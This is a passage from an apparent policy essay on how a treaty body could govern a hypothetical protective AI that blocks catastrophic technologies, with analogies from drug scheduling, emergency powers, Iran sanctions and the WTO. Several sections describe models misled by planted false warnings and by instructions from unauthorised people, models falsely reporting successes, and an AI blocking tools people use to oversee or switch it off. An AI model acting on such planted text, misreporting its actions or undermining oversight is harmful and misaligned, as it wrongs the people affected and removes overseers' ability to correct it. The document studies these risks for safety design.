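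Another remedy is to give the decision to one judge. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though it would leave that person's own errors uncorrected. Letting the AI decide alone has much the same effect. If the AI wrongly suspects 5 per cent of safe technologies, it blocks 5 per cent of them rather than 40 per cent. However, if the AI runs many separate detectors and any of them can start a block, the curse applies to the detectors too.

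A lone dissenter is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if mavericks had always deferred to their peers, although people may remember the successes more than the failures. Armstrong adds that institutions often make individual mistakes harmless. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing will look for them.

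A very sensitive trigger would be safe if a reliable review followed it. A deadlocked listing body does not provide that review, so a mistaken block stays in force. This is a good reason to let a lone judge start an investigation but not impose a block.

### Why most blocks would be wrong

A detector can seem accurate and still be wrong about nearly every technology it leads the AI to block. Suppose 1 technology in 1,000 is catastrophic, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the catastrophic ones but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 technologies, it flags 95 of the 100 catastrophic ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. If the AI blocks everything the detector flags, under 2 per cent of the 5,090 blocked technologies are catastrophic.

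An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). If 1 in 1,000 technologies is catastrophic, an alarm raises the chance to about 1 in 54. The invented figures in the earlier loss comparison gave a break-even chance of 1 in 3,000, so the block would still be worthwhile. But nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million is closer to the truth, and if it is 1 in a million, an alarm raises the chance to only about 1 in 53,000 and the AI should ignore it.

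A second test with the same error rates helps considerably if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. About 27 per cent of the technologies that failed both tests would then be catastrophic, though requiring a technology to fail both would miss about 10 of the 100 dangerous ones instead of 5. An AI that checks its own suspicion with the same data and model of the world will mostly repeat its mistakes, so someone else should run the second test.

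The listing body would also have a lot of work. With a single test, the AI would send it about 51 blocked technologies for every 1,000 inventions, and probably only one of them would be dangerous. After clearing 50 false alarms, members might check the next one less carefully.

This arithmetic is a reason to divide the job. The AI or any state could start an inquiry by raising a suspicion. The block would begin only if an independent panel found a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen and a set number of states agreed. This process would be too slow for a danger that could strike within hours, so the AI would need permission to act first in such cases. That exception would give the AI back its discretion unless the members defined it very narrowly.

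### An AI that respects precedent

Designers might hope to rely less on the trigger by making the AI cautious in general. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that one kind of cautious agent can avoid disasters that its designers never thought to describe. The agent learns from rewards and holds a large set of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence arrives.

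To choose a plan, the agent takes its most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds *β*. It then picks the plan whose worst expected result under those models is least bad. Suppose it has four models, with probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. If *β* is 0.95, it considers the three most probable. If *β* is 0.99, it considers all four, and if the least probable one predicts disaster from a plan, the agent will prefer another plan.

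The agent also has a mentor, who may be a human. It hands a decision to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before and are simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. The chance that the agent never causes such an event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

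1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the model and avoids the event. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often.

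The result has serious limits. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models, and the proof requires the true description of the world to be among them. The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires *β* to be at least 0.99999999. And the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor, who can still cause the disaster.

The theorem also fits a protective AI poorly because it is about what the agent itself causes, while the feared catastrophe would come from a laboratory. A pessimistic agent would also avoid shutting down a technology worldwide for the first time, because that would be unprecedented. If the agent also saw a possible disaster in standing aside, every option would have a worst case of zero, and it would hand the decision to its mentor. The natural mentor is the listing body, which is deadlocked, but the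 proof assumes a mentor that always chooses an action.

### Two meanings of caution

An AI assistant that isn't sure whether to delete a file can usually leave it alone and ask. A protective AI could count as cautious either for refraining from force (presumptive permission), which lets the technology spread, or for preventing the technology (presumptive prohibition), which means using force against people who may have done nothing wrong. An instruction to be cautious therefore doesn't determine which rule the AI should follow.

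Some proposals for safe AI are clearly about what an AI should refrain from doing. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems predict which of their own plans would violate rights such as life and property, and discard those plans. A legal body would have the final say on what counts as a violation. An AI built this way would hesitate to seize a laboratory's equipment. But the proposal covers only civilian systems and excludes military and security uses, so it does not apply to a protective AI, which is a security system.

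Specifying the AI's attitude to risk doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines risk aversion broadly as a dislike of options whose outcomes vary widely, and distinguishes several reasons for it. Some agents care most about avoiding the worst outcome, while others think very improbable outcomes shouldn't count. Faced with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, an AI with the first attitude would probably block the technology and an AI with the second would allow it. It would be clearer to specify what the AI may do, and whose finding it must rely on, than how cautious it should be.

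### Planted suspicions

Attackers can also exploit an instruction to be cautious. Xiao (2026), in the preprint *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, gave three AI models 51 tasks in simulated software environments. Each task had a normal version and a version in which the model would read a false warning in untrustworthy text, though the official records still showed that the task was allowed. The models worked with their normal instructions and then with added instructions to put caution first. The table shows how often a model completed the normal version but failed the one with the false warning.

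| Model | Normal instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to fool with normal instructions and the easiest once it was told to be cautious. It completed 96 per cent of the normal tasks either way, so a designer who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4 completed fewer normal tasks when told to be cautious, which suggests that the false warnings didn't cause all of its failures.

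Xiao got better results by telling the models to check each warning against official records or the underlying content, and by labelling how far to trust each source. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate rose from 13 per cent under the caution-first instructions to 100 per cent, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33 to 73 per cent. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 per cent.

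Forging the trust labels on the document tasks had little effect while the official records stayed accurate. When Xiao altered the records themselves, the models stopped on at least 93 per cent of the tasks, which was the right response given what the records now showed. The samples were small, most tasks ran only once, and GPT-5.4 both took part and judged the results.

A protective AI would be far more capable than these models, but fooling it would shut down somebody's laboratory rather than leave a document unpublished. People would also have a strong incentive to fool it. A company could pay for one alarming report about a competitor's product and, if the members then deadlocked, keep the product off the market for years. Under presumptive permission, the same report would lead at most to a warning and a failed vote. Checking would also be harder, because official records can show whether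 someone has approved a document, but no record yet shows whether a new technology is dangerous.

The wording of a suspicion could also matter. In a test with seven tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time Xiao worded a legal restriction as a warning, and never when Xiao stated the same restriction as plain facts. The other two models showed smaller differences, and DeepSeek did not show the effect again on the publishing tasks. A protective AI that reacted this way might act on a vague but alarming letter and overlook a careful scientist's report.

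### Will the AI accept the trigger only from those who hold it?

Restricting who can trigger the AI's response is of little use if the AI also takes orders from other people. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. They introduced four kinds of problems, including messages from someone other than the user asking to change the task, and prompts to alter an app that the task did not involve.

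The messages from people without authority did the most harm to the stronger models. On average, these models failed 55 per cent of the tasks they had completed without such messages. With all four kinds of trouble present, the average success rate across the 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's rate, one of the highest, fell from 96.6 to 56 per cent.

These results are evidence that models can be misled, not that they seek power, and they come from simulated apps, which are very different from worldwide enforcement. But ministers, generals and company directors would have reasons to tell a protective AI that a technology is suspect. The results suggest that its builders could not rely on its mandate alone to make it ignore them.

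### Who checks the AI's evidence?

Whoever decides that a technology is suspect, most of the evidence may come from the AI's own surveillance. A panel that sees only what the AI shows it will tend to suspect whatever the AI suspects. This could happen without the AI lying, if it passed on the incidents it rates as important under its model of risk. The AI's reports of its own actions would also need checking. In Lia and Dipta's tests, the share of runs in which a model falsely reported a success or an action rose from 27.4 to 61.4 per cent when all four kinds of trouble were present.

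Independent reviewers would need their own samples and laboratories. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the OPCW has a network of designated laboratories, which analyse samples off-site and must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status.

Reviewers could test the AI in a similar way by mixing technologies known to be harmless into the cases it assesses and counting how many it flags. In the example above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for roughly half of the blocks to be correct. Reviewers would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI had reached that rate. Its ability to catch real dangers would be harder to measure, because nobody has a collection of catastrophic technologies to test it on.

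Someone other than the AI should also keep the official record of who declared a technology suspect and on what evidence. Xiao's agents mostly obeyed such records even after an attacker had changed them, so an AI that could edit the record could in effect authorise itself.

The reviewers would have to be a small group with access to secrets, because some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish. Members who oppose the block should be able to choose some of the reviewers.

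The reviewers also need the power to cancel a block, because a deadlocked body can't act on their advice. But if they could cancel a block whenever they thought a technology was worth the risk, they would become the tie-breaker, as the European Commission did with genetically modified crops. A narrower power would let them cancel a block only if the evidence for it was false or fell below the minimum standard. They would still make some controversial decisions, since experts can disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible, but they would not decide how much risk the world should accept.

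## How do temporary prohibitions become a wider mandate?

Reviewers who may cancel a block only when the evidence for it is inadequate will leave many blocks in place. Each of those blocks may be reasonable, but nobody has decided whether the AI should prohibit so many things at once. This mandate creep can happen in four ways. The listing body may decide too few cases, so blocks pile up. A block may spread to a technology's ingredients and the research around it. The AI may come to treat threats to its own enforcement as hazards. States or companies may raise suspicions to hurt their rivals.

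### How blocks pile up

Suppose people raise 30 new suspicions a year, each one starts a block, and the listing body decides 10 cases a year. The number of undecided blocks would grow by 20 a year, reaching 200 after ten years. If half of the 100 decided cases ended in a listing, the AI would then be enforcing 50 new prohibitions that 67 members had voted for and 200 that the body had never decided on.

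If every block lapsed after two years, no more than 60 could stand at once, because only 60 suspicions arise in that time. Renewals can raise the total above 60. The table assumes that the members decide no cases and renew some share of the blocks each time they fall due.

| Share of expiring blocks renewed | Standing after ten years | Standing in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 116 | 120 |
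| 90% | 246 | 600 |
| All | 300 | No limit |

A body that renews nine blocks out of ten gets most of the growth it would have had with no time limit.

The expected-loss comparison can miss the combined harm of several blocks, because it counts only a technology's benefit over the best alternative. Suppose a new vaccine method would save 55,000 lives a year and an older one saves 50,000. Blocking the new method results in 5,000 more deaths a year. If the AI later blocks the older method too, keeping the new one blocked results in 55,000 more deaths a year than allowing it would. Nothing about the new method has changed, so someone would have to reopen the first case to notice the increase.

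### Ingredients and research

The AI can enforce a block more easily if it also controls the ingredients, but it may then block things it has already cleared. The US Drug Enforcement Administration did this with benzylfentanyl, a chemical relative of the painkiller fentanyl. It temporarily banned benzylfentanyl in 1985 because its structure resembled that of controlled drugs, then lifted the ban a year later after finding no evidence that people would abuse it. In May 2020 the agency controlled the chemical again, this time as an ingredient for making fentanyl, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. Both decisions may have been right.

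The legal standard for restricting ingredients can also be lower. The US Attorney General may control a drug's immediate precursor without making the usual findings, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. A protective AI with a similar shortcut could block machines that print DNA because many suspect techniques in biology use them. That would stop work at thousands of laboratories that nobody had suspected of anything.

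A block that spreads to research also becomes harder to lift, because it stops the experiments that clearance depends on.

### Threats to enforcement

Goertzel's AI Nanny had an explicit goal of stopping technologies that threatened its work. An AI assigned only to block a list of technologies has no such goal, but it could still conclude that it should stop them. To make sure nobody uses a blocked technique, it has to see what laboratories are doing. Strong encryption, shielded buildings and devices that detect its sensors all make it easier to violate the ban secretly, so the AI could conclude that each raises the chance of a catastrophe.

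That conclusion might be correct, but it applies equally to a newspaper that reveals where the sensors are and to a political campaign to narrow the AI's mandate. The listing body could rule out this reasoning by stating that being hard to monitor is not grounds for suspicion. The AI would still need permission to defend its equipment against attack, and the drafters would have to distinguish attacking the AI from avoiding or opposing it.

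### Suspicions against rivals

Planting alarming reports about a competitor's product leads to more such reports, because a state whose product is blocked can gain a bargaining chip by getting its rival's product blocked too. If states planted twenty of these reports a year and half of them drew a retaliatory report, that would produce the 30 in the example above without anyone having found a danger.

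Two states could also reduce the number of temporary prohibitions by agreeing to clear each other's products. But the members would then be clearing technologies for reasons unrelated to safety, and one of those products might be dangerous.

### A two-year order that lasted more than seven

US drug law offers a well-documented case of a temporary prohibition that became permanent. It sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the DEA can add a drug permanently, the health department must analyse eight factors, such as the drug's effects and its history of abuse.

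The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) explains that in 1984 Congress created a shortcut for substances that pose an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The DEA may temporarily place such a substance in Schedule I after considering three of the eight factors. PolicyRisk adds that courts can't review the order. The time limit was originally one year plus a six-month extension, but Congress doubled it in 2012 to two years plus a one-year extension, according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

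Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and small changes to the molecule produce new drugs. From 2015 the DEA issued eight temporary orders against 17 chemical relatives of fentanyl. Each time, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule again and traffickers sold the result as an uncontrolled substance. On 6 February 2018 the agency therefore banned the whole class of uncontrolled substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, including those that nobody had yet brought to market.

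DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) justified the wider order partly by arguing that traffickers were circumventing the temporary controls and that public safety required controls they could not easily evade. The class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

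The order could last three years at most. The DEA could not make it permanent on its own without the eight-factor analysis for the whole class, and health officials doubted that anyone could analyse so many substances, some of which did not exist yet. On the day the order was due to expire in 2020, Congress extended it to May 2021, the first of ten extensions.

Some extensions were very short. A December 2021 spending bill moved the deadline by three weeks, according to the hearing record in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Overdose Crisis* (2021). The Biden administration and the committee's leading Republicans all wanted a permanent ban but disagreed about whether traffickers should face mandatory minimum sentences. Extending the ban kept it in force while each side held out for its own terms.

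One Republican warned that these substances would be "street legal" once the new extension ran out, although prosecutors could still have used a 1986 law against close copies of controlled drugs. They would have had to prove more in each case. The warning probably made another extension easier to support. A deadlocked listing body would hear similar warnings each time a block was about to lapse, and they would be more frightening if people suspected the technology could cause a catastrophe.

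The U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent that July, more than seven years after the temporary order. It kept the DEA's definition of the class and applied the mandatory minimum sentences. It did not include a faster way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless, which several competing bills had proposed.

Temporary orders don't always end this way. In 2002 the DEA temporarily banned a drug called TFMPP, then lifted the ban 18 months later because the health department did not recommend permanent control. The process worked for a single substance that officials could assess, but it failed for the class, which was probably impossible to assess.

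### Did the class ban do any good?

Westlake (2025), an emergency physician who describes himself as the policy's main architect, told the Senate that "no one can die from ingesting something never created". Many law enforcement officials agree that the ban reduced the incentive to invent new versions of fentanyl. GAO found that police and other agencies reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl relatives that were not individually scheduled in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019.

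The later figure leaves out 5,065 reports about 11 substances that the DEA had scheduled by name shortly before the class order. If the earlier figure includes those 11, as it appears to, counting them in both figures gives a fall of about 17 per cent instead of 89. GAO did not try to establish what caused the fall. Overdose deaths linked to fentanyl kept rising, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which the order did not cover.

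Opponents argue that chemical structure is a poor guide to harm. The DEA had scheduled by name 31 relatives of fentanyl that would otherwise have fallen within the class, and five of them have accepted medical uses. One of the five, remifentanil, relieves pain during surgery. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration told Congress that it had studied 25 substances in the class. Some were inert, and at least one acted like naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

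By then the health department had assessed 15 substances individually and found that all were opioids with a high potential for abuse. But forensic laboratories had already detected all 15. Traffickers sell drugs that have the effect buyers want, so these findings are weak evidence about the thousands of substances that nobody has sold.

Civil rights groups objected for a different reason, warning in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) that the class ban would worsen pretrial detention, mass incarceration and racial disparities in prison. Others told GAO that courts might convict people over substances that do no harm, because prosecutors no longer had to prove a drug's effect.

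The evidence on research is mixed. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, and half got an answer within 56 days of submitting a complete application. However, 19 of the 28 already had a Schedule I registration and were only changing it. Of the 27 registrations active in mid-2020, 13 were for detecting the drugs, six were for DEA contract work, and eight were for other studies of how the substances act or how to make them.

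Those numbers don't include scientists who never applied. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that getting all the approvals for Schedule I research can take more than a year. Some research organisations said that students and junior scientists choose other subjects to avoid the trouble. The organisations also described a catch-22, in which a Schedule I substance is labelled medically useless but is hard to study because of its Schedule I status, so researchers struggle to check whether the label is right. The DEA replied that nothing had impeded research on these substances.

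The 2025 law was supposed to let many researchers with federal funding or an approved clinical trial start 30 days after notifying the DEA, without waiting for individual approval. The government had six months to write the rules, and Congressman Steve Cohen, in a letter to the Attorney General, gave the missed deadline as 16 January 2026. The advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* that the rules had still not appeared. The permanent ban, however, had applied from the day the law was enacted. A listing body could make the same mistake by letting blocks start automatically while research exemptions wait for somebody to act.

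### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets an American president declare an emergency to use special powers that Congress has written into other laws. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. As first written, the Act let majorities in both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot bypass the president in this way. Congress changed the Act in 1985, and ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

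Emergencies therefore tend to continue even though the law sets them to expire. A president can renew one with a signature, while opponents may need two-thirds of both the Senate and the House to override a veto. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has lasted for more than 45 years, and more than 40 emergencies were in force in 2025. In 2019 the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and the House agreed. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House could not override him, and the emergency continued.

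An emergency's length alone doesn't prove abuse. Most of the old emergencies support sanctions that Congress has never seriously tried to end, and in 2023 Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency with President Biden's signature. The effect of *Chadha* carries over best to a protective AI. The 1976 Act gave Congress an easy way to end emergencies, and Congress lost it because of a ruling in a deportation case. A listing body could lose a safeguard in the same way, through a change to another part of the AI's mandate.

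### When a narrow list ends in a wide ban

A rule that lets the AI enforce only the list can also lead to a very broad prohibition. For decades Britain banned drugs by naming them or their chemical families. Chemists altered the molecules, and shops openly sold the results as "legal highs". From 2011 ministers could ban a substance for up to a year while experts studied it, but new ones kept appearing. Parliament then passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which prohibits supplying almost anything that affects the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and a few other things.

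A 2018 Home Office review of the Act found that shops had largely stopped selling the drugs and that fewer adults in the general population were using them. Street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and homeless people and prisoners were still using synthetic cannabinoids. Comparing the years before and after the Act cannot show how much of the decline it caused. The government kept the older list alongside the blanket ban and added nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, to it in 2023, which made it a crime to possess the gas for recreational use as well as to supply it.

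The fentanyl order followed a similar course. The DEA banned the class only after eight narrower orders had covered 17 named substances. A supporter of presumptive prohibition could fairly argue that lists encourage evasion, which eventually persuades lawmakers to ban everything similar.

Parliament debated the whole British expansion and voted for it, so it was not mandate creep. People who think the Act is too broad know which vote they need to reverse. If the AI imposed 200 blocks that its overseers never decided on, nobody would have voted for the total, and opponents would have to reverse the blocks case by case. The British example is still a strong reason to expect pressure for broad entries on the AI's list, and a two-thirds threshold would resist that pressure better than a simple majority.

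### Enforcement that never fades

Human governments often stop enforcing old prohibitions, or never enforce them much. According to figures the Congressional Research Service collected, courts sentenced only two people under the fentanyl class order in fiscal year 2019, compared with 895 for trafficking fentanyl itself. In fiscal year 2020, the numbers were one and 1,023. Supporters can read these numbers as evidence that the order deterred people, and critics can read them as a sign that it was unnecessary.

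A protective AI would fully enforce every block its overseers had not yet ruled on, the oldest as strictly as the newest. Many bad human laws soften with neglect because officials have other priorities and juries may refuse to convict, but neither would weaken the AI's blocks.

Other problems would be smaller. Much of the opposition to the class ban was about prison, and an AI that can stop production may not need to punish anybody. Production also couldn't simply move to another country, because a worldwide enforcer would cover that country too. American border seizures of fentanyl and its relatives coming from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to 10 in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year, but seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

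The AI could also keep better records. American sentencing and seizure data mostly don't separate cases under the class order from others, so Congress kept extending the order without knowing how often it was used. The AI could publish daily figures on the number, age and estimated cost of its blocks. Members could then easily see the mandate growing, though they would still need the votes to reverse it.

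### A cost, or a permanent loss of self-government?

Two hundred mistaken blocks on medicines and materials could do enormous harm, but 67 members could lift them all in an afternoon if they agreed. That kind of harm belongs in the expected-loss comparison, alongside the other lost benefits.

The loss could become permanent if the AI blocked things people need to change the mandate, such as private communication, independent research, or tools for inspecting the AI and switching it off. The case for accepting more wrong blocks than wrong permissions was that people who survive a wrong block can recognise the mistake and choose differently. They can't do that if the AI controls what they can find out or has blocked the means of stopping it. A long block could slowly have the same result if, after 50 years, no human understood the technology well enough to argue for clearing it.

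In the earlier five-year example, the AI should block a technology if its chance of being catastrophic is above about 1 in 3,000. Suppose each block also adds a chance *c* that people lose control of the AI for good, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. By a rough calculation, the threshold doubles to about 1 in 1,500 if *c* is 1 in 31,000, and rises to about 1 in 93 if *c* is 1 in 1,000.

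Nobody can measure *c*, and it would vary greatly between blocks. It is probably close to zero for a painkiller but could be large for encryption or for software that audits the AI. It therefore makes sense to treat most creep as a drawback but to exempt the technologies people use to oversee the AI from provisional blocks. The AI could then stop those technologies only after 67 members voted to list them.

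The exemption would carry its own risk, because a device that can disable the AI would help both citizens who want to end its mandate and someone who wants to build a listed weapon. If the members deadlocked over such a device, it would stay legal, and they would be accepting some danger of catastrophe to keep control of the AI.

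## Can time limits and voting rules avoid the choice?

A listing body that accepts neither lasting permission nor an endless block might try something in between, such as a block that expires after a month. The closest existing text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It covers only artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The draft was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone building such a system until they can do it safely. Human inspectors would enforce the treaty, rather than a protective AI, but it lets an official prohibit something before the governments have agreed.

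### Thirty days in a draft treaty

The draft bans the largest AI training runs and restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. An Executive Council governs it, at first with only the United States and China as members. The Council needs consensus to change anything. A Director-General heads a technical body below the Council, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions.

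Article III makes an exception for urgent cases. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days. After that it needs the Council's approval, which either member can veto.

Suppose a laboratory makes rapid progress with a brain-inspired kind of AI that the restrictions don't yet cover. The Director-General prohibits the research, and the laboratory stops. The United States wants to keep the prohibition, but China does not, so it lapses after 30 days and the laboratory starts work again. Neither government has changed its mind, and the research is as dangerous as before. For research outside the existing restrictions, the draft therefore amounts to presumptive permission with a 30-day delay.

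The article also has two gaps. It does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same prohibition on day 31 and every month after that. China could not easily respond by dismissing the Director-General, because that would presumably take consensus too. It is also unclear whether a member's veto can end an emergency change before day 30. Depending on how lawyers filled these gaps, the prohibition could last a day, a month or indefinitely.

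Elsewhere in the draft, disagreement has the opposite effect. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement between them stops the run. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and expect negotiators to revise it.

A time limit postpones the choice of default, because the drafters must still decide what happens when it expires. The block can lapse, continue or go to somebody else for a decision. The seabed mining deadline caused so much argument partly because its drafters had not made clear what had to happen once it passed.

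The delay can still be valuable if it is long enough to learn something. Thirty days might be enough for experts to check a calculation, but probably not to finish an animal study. If nobody learns anything, the benefit is small. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a dangerous technology has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A 30-day block avoids a risk of about 0.17 per cent, and the 2 per cent yearly risk starts when the block ends.

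### Majorities that grow

In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a more gradual expiry for the emergency powers that governments take after a terrorist attack, such as detaining people without the usual evidence. Under his plan, these powers would need more and more support to continue.

| Period | Support needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week (two weeks if the legislature is not sitting) | None |
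| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman thought few emergencies would win 80 per cent of the vote for long unless terrorists kept striking. He expected governments to use their powers more carefully if they knew they would soon need the opposition's votes. They would also be tempted to hide their mistakes, so he gave the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and access to all documents.

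His plan closes one of the gaps in the MIRI draft. After an emergency expires, the support needed to declare a new one starts at the level the old one had reached and drops one step every two months. A government therefore can't let an emergency lapse and declare it again the next day with a bare majority.

South Africa's constitution has a shorter version, in which a simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, but every later extension takes 60 per cent. Ackerman welcomed this but noted that a party with a large majority could keep extending an emergency on its own. Poland allows 90 days and only one extension, of 60 days. Ackerman thought a fixed end like this would tempt officials to break the law if the emergency was still going on. A well-built protective AI would obey the deadline, but people would still face the danger.

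In the 100-member body, a block with 58 supporters would pass the first vote but fail the second by two votes, ending about 10 to 14 weeks after it began. The later thresholds of 70 and 80 per cent would hardly matter, because 67 members can already list the technology permanently. Ackerman's plan would therefore end every block on which members remained deadlocked, and the number of supporters would affect only how soon it ended.

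Ackerman designed the plan for terrorism, which he argued does not threaten the existence of established democracies, so if a state of emergency ends too early, a new attack can revive support for it. If a block ends too early on a technology that destroys civilisation the first time something goes wrong, the block cannot be restored. His plan suits a body that worries more about blocks becoming permanent than about lifting one too soon.

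### A veto that restores the ban

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used a vote in which deadlock had the opposite result. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions through resolution 2231. Restoring sanctions ordinarily takes a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

The negotiators reversed the question put to the Council. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to *continue* the relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. Galbraith (2021) calls this a "trigger termination" and notes that it effectively let any one of seven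 nations end key parts of the Council's original resolution on the deal with 30 days' notice.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, with nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China asked for six more months of talks and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Because the veto was reversed, the three governments did not need Russian or Chinese consent to restore them. The veto itself did not decide the result, since relief had too little support to pass anyway.

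Russia and China reject the outcome. Russia argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke snapback. The British representative replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes Iran is in breach. At the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). In Russia's view, the whole resolution expired on 18 October.

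The United States had already tried the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020) contains the US claim that the sanctions were back because the Council had not adopted a resolution to continue the relief. The relief was still in place five years later, when the Europeans ended it.

The deadlock has since moved to the bodies that monitor the sanctions. By mid-September 2026, the sanctions committee still had no chair and could not work. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts that 11 members supported, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). They had also rejected eight candidates for the panel. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every state.

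Governments can disagree for years about whether sanctions exist, but a protective AI must either stop a technology or leave it alone. If 58 members said someone had validly triggered a block and 42 disagreed, the AI would have to settle the legal question itself. To avoid that, its mandate would need to name a person or court whose ruling on the trigger it must follow, at least until a fixed date. The AI could enforce a block without a committee chair, but members could still obstruct the appointment of the people who check its evidence.

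### A report that only everyone can reject

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes its legal rulings even harder to stop. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the complaint and writes a report. If no party appeals first, the report stands unless all the members agree to reject it, including the government that won. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls this rule "negative consensus."

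A single WTO member can still block the appointment of appeal judges, and the United States has done so for years. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). A losing government can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to a court that has no judges. Lester reports in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports have gone "into the void" in this way.

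On 23 June 2026, the United States refused for the 98th time a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies, according to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*. The United States says the WTO has not addressed its fundamental concerns about how the system works.

The United States could weaken the rule on panel reports without changing it, by refusing to appoint judges. A listing body could face the same problem if it made blocks hard to lift but let any member veto appointments to the panel that reviews the blocks. It could let reviewers stay until the members agree on successors, but members who liked the current reviewers would then have a reason never to agree. Drawing names by lot from an approved pool would avoid that, though the members would have to agree on the pool.

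### From one member to a hundred

Voting rules for renewing a block and for lifting it can be compared by how many votes each requires to keep the block. If all 100 members vote, a rule that takes *k* votes to lift a block has the same effect as one that takes 101 − *k* votes to keep it. If lifting takes 60 votes, for example, any 41 members can keep the block.

| Voting rule | Members needed to keep the block | Result with 58 in favour |
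|---|---|---|
| Renewal by consensus, as in the MIRI draft | 100 | Ends |
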